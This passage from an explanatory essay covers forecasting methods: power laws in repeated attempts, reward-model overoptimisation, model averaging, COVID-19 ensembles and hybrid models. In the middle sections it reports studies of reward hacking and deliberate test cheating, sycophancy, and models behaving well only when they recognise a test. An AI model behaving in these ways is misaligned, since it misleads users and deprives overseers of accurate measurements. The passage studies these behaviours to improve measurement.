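To see how this works, suppose the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with a first parameter of 0.3:

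1. Near zero, the share of problems with a p below some small value x is proportional to x^0.3.
2. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with a p well above 1/k. Most of those still unsolved have a p of around 1/k or less.
3. The share of such problems is proportional to (1/k)^0.3, so average failure falls roughly as k^(−0.3).

Since 10^(−0.3) is 0.50, making ten times as many attempts halves the failures. The table sets the Beta distribution's second parameter to 1, which makes the average p 23%, and compares the mixture with a single problem with p = 23%.

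| Attempts | Failure on one problem with p = 23% | Average failure over the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | About 4 in a trillion | 22% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 11% |

Someone who knew only the average first-attempt success rate would expect a hundred attempts to solve every problem. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires the number of very hard problems to follow a power law as their success rates approach zero. This explains where the power law comes from, and a forecaster can estimate its exponent from the spread of success rates across problems instead of from the curve.

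The forecast depends on problems the model has almost never solved. If the model solves even the hardest problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, the failure rate goes back to falling exponentially after a few thousand attempts. If some problems are impossible for the model, the failure rate levels off. A small sample isn't enough to distinguish either case from a power law that continues.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested several forecasting methods on mathematics and coding problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each, using a small part of the data to forecast the rest. The usual method, a straight line on logarithmic axes, did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues' method of fitting the spread of difficulties did better but consistently underestimated success over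 many attempts. Fitting a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures came closest. Knowing the mechanism helped here, although the data couldn't show whether it holds for problems where the chance of success per attempt is below one in 10,000. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to an AI that learns from its failures.

### Optimising an imperfect reward

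To make a language model more helpful, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then optimise the language model's answers for a high predicted reward. Since the prediction is imperfect, too much optimisation can make the answers worse even as their predicted reward keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and supplied the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. The amount of optimisation is K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. With d = √K, the true reward R followed

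- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward
- R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

In both curves, α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times its peak distance.

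Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to data and write that they chose the forms "through experimentation". The form for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. They did make one advance prediction. After choosing the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held. This is less of an extrapolation than it sounds, because K equals ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, so sixty times as many answers increased d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

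Later theory explains the rise well. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is about σ√(2 ln n) above the average. For large n, ln n is close to K, so the gain is about σ√(2K), which is proportional to d. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that no method can beat this limit in their model, and added a second limit based on the amount of human feedback. People who have made M comparisons have looked at no more than 2M answers, so the gain can't exceed what picking the best of 2M answers would give. It therefore grows at most as √(ln M), however hard the developer optimises.

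Aouad and colleagues tested the second limit with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward and ln M explained 99.0%. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models. Here, the choice of curve makes little difference to the forecast. If both curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then a further thousandfold increase in data would multiply the gain in peak reward since 600 comparisons by 1.85 under √(ln M) and by 2.11 under ln M.

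The theory explains much less about the decline. Random error in the reward model doesn't cause a decline by itself. If the error is independent of true quality and both follow bell curves, a fixed share of every increase in predicted reward is real. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model that learned to prefer longer answers may keep preferring them after the extra length stops helping.

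Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the result of optimising against a reward model depends mostly on its extreme errors. If very large errors are common enough, optimisation can reach any predicted reward while the answers are no better than at the start. If large errors are rare enough and independent of quality, true quality can keep rising. Large errors seemed rare enough in the two reward models they examined. That doesn't explain the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues found, so the errors probably aren't independent of quality.

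A decline isn't inevitable either, since a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-n must eventually do harm. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), that analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

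The fitted curve has still worked in a new setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning form to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic. A forecaster can use it for similar training runs, but Gao and colleagues warn that it may fail once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

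### Does misbehaviour grow with ability?

All the curves so far describe a single model or models trained the same way. Forecasting the next generation requires a trend across models. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, that trend has changed direction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early work by Perez and others in which larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. But in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models gave in to users' wrong opinions less often. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found the same on medical questions for the Qwen 3 family, with a much weaker trend for Llama 3.

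*SycoPhantasy* (2026) fits a straight line in which sycophancy falls with the logarithm of model size. The line explains 93% of the variation, but the reported statistics imply that it was fitted to only six models, all of them small models that judge images. It would also predict a negative sycophancy rate for a large enough model.

Whether sycophancy rises or falls with capability can depend on the questions. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested models on 100 hard mathematics problems with wrong hints. GPT-3.5 never followed the hint, while the far more capable GPT-5.1 followed it on eight problems. The paper suggests that justifying a wrong answer to a hard problem takes some skill. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints 24% to 32% of the time. As with inverse scaling, a curve fitted to one set of questions would mislead a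 forecaster about another.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) made an early claim that test awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, also changes regularly with model size. It studied 15 models with up to 70 billion weights, leaving out the Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) then measured, within two model families, how well a simple classifier could detect test awareness from a model's internal activity, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gemma 2, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.59 as size increased from 2 to 27 billion weights. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered. Neither family followed a power law, though what a classifier can detect inside a model may differ from what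 affects its behaviour.

Reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, has the most varied results:

- *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time, and warns that cheating may have moved to harder tasks.
- *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Part of this gap may simply be lack of skill, since weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests.
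- *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found something closer to a threshold. In one training environment, a model with 1.5 billion weights cheated 8% of the time, and models with 7 to 8 billion cheated 45% to 50% of the time.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a Scale AI study, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked software tasks that models had passed and counted those with clear evidence of deliberate cheating. Their results show how wrong an extrapolation could have been.

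| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Any rising curve fitted to the first two columns would have failed to predict the fall in the third. The latest models also passed fewer of the tasks that allow cheating, but this explains only a little of the fall. Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Luo and colleagues didn't keep the test conditions identical across models, and they don't establish what caused the fall.

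None of these measurements supports a particular functional form for how misbehaviour changes with ability. Even whether it rises or falls depends on the behaviour, the test and the model family.

### Why safety trends are harder to extrapolate

Developers want higher ability scores and lower rates of misbehaviour, so they have a reason to change a bad safety trend. Future misbehaviour rates then depend partly on how developers respond, much as COVID-19 deaths depended on how people reacted to the epidemic. A forecaster would need to predict the developers' next training methods, which model size and computing power don't determine.

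Training a model against a measure can also make the measure misleading. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a small model, meant to keep a password secret, so that the straight-line forecast of its worst behaviour would be more accurate. Without safeguards, the training cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but it did so by making the model more dangerous, raising its highest probability of leaking the password from about 0.11 to over 0.5. When they allowed only changes that lowered the risk, both the forecast and the behaviour improved. They still recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training, since a model could lower its risk score by leaking the password later in its reply.

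Test awareness can hide a trend completely. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, recognises a share q of tests, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate r. Then

measured rate = (1 − q) · r

If r doubles from 10% to 20% between two generations while q rises from 20% to 80%, the measured rate halves, from 8% to 4%. Repeating the same tests more often wouldn't reveal that the real rate had doubled. A separate estimate of q would help, but the evidence on how test awareness changes with model size is too inconsistent to estimate q from a curve.

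Safety measurements can also hit a ceiling. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's o3 gave in to pressure 18% of the time, compared with 13% for the older GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 started with a "truth-bias" of 92.5%, which left it little room to agree more, so its lower rate isn't evidence of greater resistance.

Rare failures provide little data for fitting a curve. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% only when p is more than about 3/n. GPT-6 Astra's zero violations on 96 tasks are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, for each model in the trend. Jones and colleagues avoid much of this testing by using probabilities instead of counting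 failures when the harmful behaviour is one specific answer, because a single run of the model gives that answer's probability. For behaviour that can take many forms, they had to sample the same prompt 100 to 500 times.

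## What should a forecaster do when the models disagree?

The data often support more than one curve. Under BIC, the straight line was 52% likely and the bent curve 48% likely on the invented yearly series, although their forecasts for year 23 differed by a factor of 90. Choosing only the line would ignore a curve that is almost as probable. The usual alternative is to keep both and give each a weight.

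### Weights when no model is true

Bayesian model averaging weights each forecast by the probability of its model:

P(outcome | data) = Σ P(outcome | model k, data) · P(model k | data)

The last factor combines the model's prior probability with the probability of the data under that model, which BIC approximates. The weights add up to 1.

The weights can depend heavily on how vague the forecaster's beliefs about the parameters were before fitting. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1, but for which the forecaster had assumed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Assuming a standard deviation of 100 instead would hardly change the fitted model but would divide its probability by about ten. A forecaster who is vague about how much growth might bend can therefore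 accidentally give the bent curve very little weight.

Bayesian averaging also assumes that one of the candidates is true. If none is, more data can lead the method to give nearly all the weight to a wrong model. Yao and colleagues drew readings from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and compared eight candidates with the right spread, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. If the readings average exactly 3.4, the odds favouring the candidate centred on 3 over the one centred on 4 are e^(0.1n) to 1 after n readings, which is 2.7 to 1 after ten readings and 148 to 1 after fifty.

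Stacking drops the question of which model is true. It chooses the weights w that would have best predicted each reading from the others:

maximise Σᵢ ln( Σₖ wₖ · p(yᵢ | other readings, model k) )

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In the example, putting 60% on the candidate at 3 and 40% on the one at 4 gets the centre right, but the standard deviation is 1.11 instead of 1. The spread is slightly wrong because a weighted mixture can't reproduce a true distribution that arose in some other way, as Yoo (2018) notes in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. Stacking predicted better than Bayesian averaging in this example, except with very few readings.

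Duplicate models also cause less trouble for stacking than for Bayesian averaging. As Yao and colleagues added copies of the candidate at 4, Bayesian averaging gave it more weight and predicted worse, while stacking stayed the same. A forecaster who lists five slightly different exponentials and one logistic, all equally weighted, gives the exponential five times the prior probability of the logistic.

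Stacking assumes that predicting the held-out readings resembles the forecaster's task. For a trend, the held-out readings should come after the ones used in the fit, as in a hindcast. Stacking also needs more data than many AI trends have. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than five readings per parameter, and the invented series has three or four per parameter.

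### What the COVID-19 Forecast Hub found

Equal weights did surprisingly well in a large public test. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them into an ensemble, first using the mean and later the median.

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models, including the ensemble, over 79 weeks on their forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The score penalises ranges that are too wide and ranges that miss the actual number of deaths. The baseline predicts that deaths will stay at last week's level.

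| Model | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| IHME's transmission model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Least accurate model | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble beat the best single model by only about 3%, but nobody knew in April 2020 which model that would be. The ensemble ranked in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts, although it ranked first less often than any other model. The most accurate individual models included both mechanistic models and curve fits.

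Weighting the models by recent accuracy can improve on giving them equal weight, but not reliably. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested six ways of doing so on three seasons of American flu forecasts. At least one beat the equal-weight median each season, both nationally and by state, but not consistently the same one. A weighted median based on the previous six weeks lowered the national error by 3% and 9% in the first two seasons, then raised it by 8% in the third. Frutos and colleagues still lean towards the equal-weight median, and add that such weights had worked for COVID-19 deaths, where the models' relative accuracy was stable, but less well for cases, where it changed from week to week.

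The median also protects against a model whose forecasts are occasionally far off. On real COVID-19 data, the median of the 14 models that Béchade and colleagues tested was off by 14% one week ahead and 27% two weeks ahead, better than any single model. The plain mean was off by 22% and 145%, probably because a few models sometimes gave absurd forecasts. One of them was off by 343% on average at two weeks.

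No average can remove an error that all the models share. If each of n models has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the typical error of their mean is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 28 models cuts the error by 28%, and averaging infinitely many would cut it by only 29%. The Hub's models did share errors, as they tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling.

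Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow infections by weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that ensembles again did best overall. But as cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% forecast ranges. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that a similar ensemble was no better than assuming no change when forecasting cases three and four weeks ahead.

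The AI forecasts in an ensemble would probably have highly correlated errors, because so many of them start from the same METR measurements. The Hub could also check its models every week, which someone combining forecasts for 2032 can't do.

### Keeping the part of the mechanism that works

A forecaster can also combine models at an earlier stage, by keeping the equations that seem reliable and letting data replace the rest. Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues, in *Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of mechanistic and non-mechanistic models*, tested this on 21 laboratory populations of flour beetles, which eat their own young. The full mechanistic model tracks larvae (L), pupae (P) and adults (A) in steps of two weeks:

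- L(t) = b · A(t−1) · e^(−c₁L(t−1) − c₂A(t−1))
- P(t) = (1 − m₁) · L(t−1)
- A(t) = P(t−1) · e^(−c₃A(t−1)) + (1 − m₂) · A(t−1)

The exponential terms stand for cannibalism, b for reproduction, and m₁ and m₂ for deaths from other causes. The experimenters already knew c₃ and m₂, which left seven unknowns, including the three starting populations.

One hybrid kept only the third equation. It used the actual pupa counts where they were available, then predicted later counts with state-space reconstruction, the method from the salmon forecasts, which looks for similar stretches in the past. The only unknown was the starting number of adults.

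The team added 20% noise to the counts, fitted each model to the first 32 readings and predicted the last nine. For each life stage, at least one hybrid beat both the full model and pure reconstruction for the first two or three steps. After that, the hybrids and the full model did about equally well. Lagergren and colleagues think the hybrids did better because they removed parameters that the data couldn't determine, mostly in the larva equation. They tried six hybrids and highlighted those that did best on the test readings, so the advantage may be smaller for a forecaster who must choose one in advance.

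Another kind of hybrid keeps the whole mechanism but corrects it whenever new data arrive. Albers, Levine and colleagues (2017), in *Personalized glucose forecasting for type 2 diabetes using data assimilation*, used models of glucose and insulin with 30 and 70 parameters, far too many to fit from a few finger-prick readings a day. After each reading, the method moves its estimate part of the way from the forecast to the measurement:

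new estimate = forecast + K · (measurement − forecast)

K is larger when the forecast is less certain than the measurement. The method also adjusts some of the model's parameters, so the model gradually adapts to the person. The forecasts matched or beat those of diabetes educators, but the study included only five people.

In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), a Google AI system produced hybrids of existing COVID-19 models. Of 26 hybrids, 11 beat both of the models they came from. One of these 11 combined a model based on the theory of disease spread with an autoregressive model. The comparison was retrospective and covered only three weekly rounds of forecasts, so it is weak evidence for any particular hybrid.

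### Finding the observation that separates two curves

A new measurement can sometimes settle the disagreement. According to *GPdoemd* (2018), Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965 that the next measurement be taken where the models' predictions differ most. In *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (1967), Box and Hill developed a later version that selects the measurement expected to most reduce doubt about which model is right.

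Suppose two curves predict time horizons of 40 and 80 hours on a certain date, and measurement error has a standard deviation σ of 0.4 in natural logarithms. A typical reading is then within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. If both curves start out equally likely, a reading of x hours moves the odds on the faster one to

odds = exp( ln(80/40) · ln(x/56.6) / σ² )

where 56.6 is the geometric mean of 40 and 80. A reading of exactly 80 hours gives exp(0.693 × 0.347 / 0.16), or about 4.5 to 1, which makes the faster curve 82% likely. A reading of 60 hours gives only 1.3 to 1. If the faster curve is right, there is still a 19% chance that the reading will fall below 56.6 and favour the slower one.

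This calculation treats both predictions as exact. If each also has an uncertainty of 0.3, the combined standard deviation is 0.5, and a reading of 80 hours gives a ratio of only 2.6 to 1.

The same calculation shows how long to wait. Suppose both curves start from the same horizon with a first doubling of four months, but on one of them each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A reading that falls on the faster curve gives odds of 20 to 1 in its favor only once the two predictions are a factor of 2.7 apart, which takes a little over 19 months. If better tests halve the measurement error, a factor of 1.6 is enough, and the wait falls to 15 months. Averaging four readings would also halve the error, but only if their errors are independent, which they aren't when the readings come from the same flawed tasks.

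A forecaster may be able to choose between a constant hazard rate and METR's logistic without waiting for a new AI model. The two curves can give an AI the same 50% horizon but very different 99% horizons, so testing it on many very short tasks would distinguish them.

The best place to measure depends on the curves' parameters as well as their form. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) warns that a design can lose much of its efficiency if the assumed parameter values are wrong, so a forecaster should repeat the calculation with several plausible values. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends simulating the measurement first to check that it could identify the right model.

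### What to check before trusting either kind of model

A plausible account of the causes isn't enough to outweigh a trend that has forecast well. Before giving a mechanistic model more weight than the trend, a forecaster should check four things:

1. Has anyone measured the important parameters independently of the series being forecast? Monod's yield came from other flasks. Most of the numbers in Kwa's model of AI research are educated guesses.
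2. Does the model beat the simple trend in a hindcast? Both must use only what people knew at the time. A model that receives the actual later growth in computing power will look better than it could have been in practice.
3. Has it correctly predicted something that the trend did not? Continued exponential growth can't favour a mechanism over a trend if both predicted it. The AI Futures Model did predict that AI would speed up research, but got the size badly wrong.
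4. Does the answer survive small changes to the equation? When Ord replaced a power law with A log A, growth still accelerated but the infinity disappeared. A forecaster could keep the prediction of acceleration and drop the date of the infinity.

A model that fails some of these checks can still rule out some curves. It just shouldn't set the date.

The trend needs checking too:

- The measure should mean the same thing throughout. METR's trend is weaker on this point because its tasks have changed.
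- There should be no known limit within the period of the forecast. A benchmark score of 90% can't double.
- The forces behind the trend should stay the same. They changed for IHME's curve when states lifted social distancing.

The results of these checks may depend on the year being forecast. If spending on computing power can grow at its present rate until about 2030, the horizon trend should get more weight in a forecast for 2028 than in one for 2033.

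### When an average hides too much

Averaging works well when models make many small, unrelated errors, but badly when they disagree about one major point. For year 23 of the invented series, the choice between averaging the values and averaging their logarithms matters more than any refinement of the weights. With weights of 52% and 48%, averaging the values gives a forecast 44 times the straight line's, while averaging the logarithms gives one only 9 times as large.

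Combined ranges can mislead in a similar way. Suppose one model predicts a horizon of 30 to 50 hours and another predicts 3,000 to 5,000. The Hub combined its models percentile by percentile. Doing that here on a logarithmic scale gives a range of 300 to 500 hours, to which both models assign very low probability. Bayesian averaging and stacking mix the probabilities instead, which keeps a separate peak for each model. Reporting only the middle of the mixture would hide those peaks.

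Many decisions depend on how likely each curve is, rather than on the middle forecast. If preparing for the faster curve costs $1 million and being caught unprepared by it would cost $20 million, preparation is worthwhile whenever that curve has more than a 5% chance of being right. A hospital that orders supplies every week can reasonably rely on an average because its mistakes partly cancel out over many orders, but someone making a single irreversible decision doesn't have that protection.

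Disagreement between models can also help predict how accurate a forecast will be. In Béchade and colleagues' simulated outbreaks, the spread between the models correlated at 0.51 with the error of their median a week later. The error was usually small when the models agreed closely, but could be small or very large when they disagreed. The researchers want more validation before anyone uses this in practice, but the result is a reason to publish the spread next to the average.

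The models may also disagree because they rest on different assumptions. The Hub asked teams to allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most of their forecasts depended on particular assumptions about both. If one forecast assumes restrictions will stay and another assumes they will end, their average doesn't describe what would happen in either case. If two AI forecasts differ because one assumes spending on chips will keep growing and the other doesn't, it is more useful to publish both and state the assumption behind each. Readers can then follow the spending figures and see which forecast still applies.
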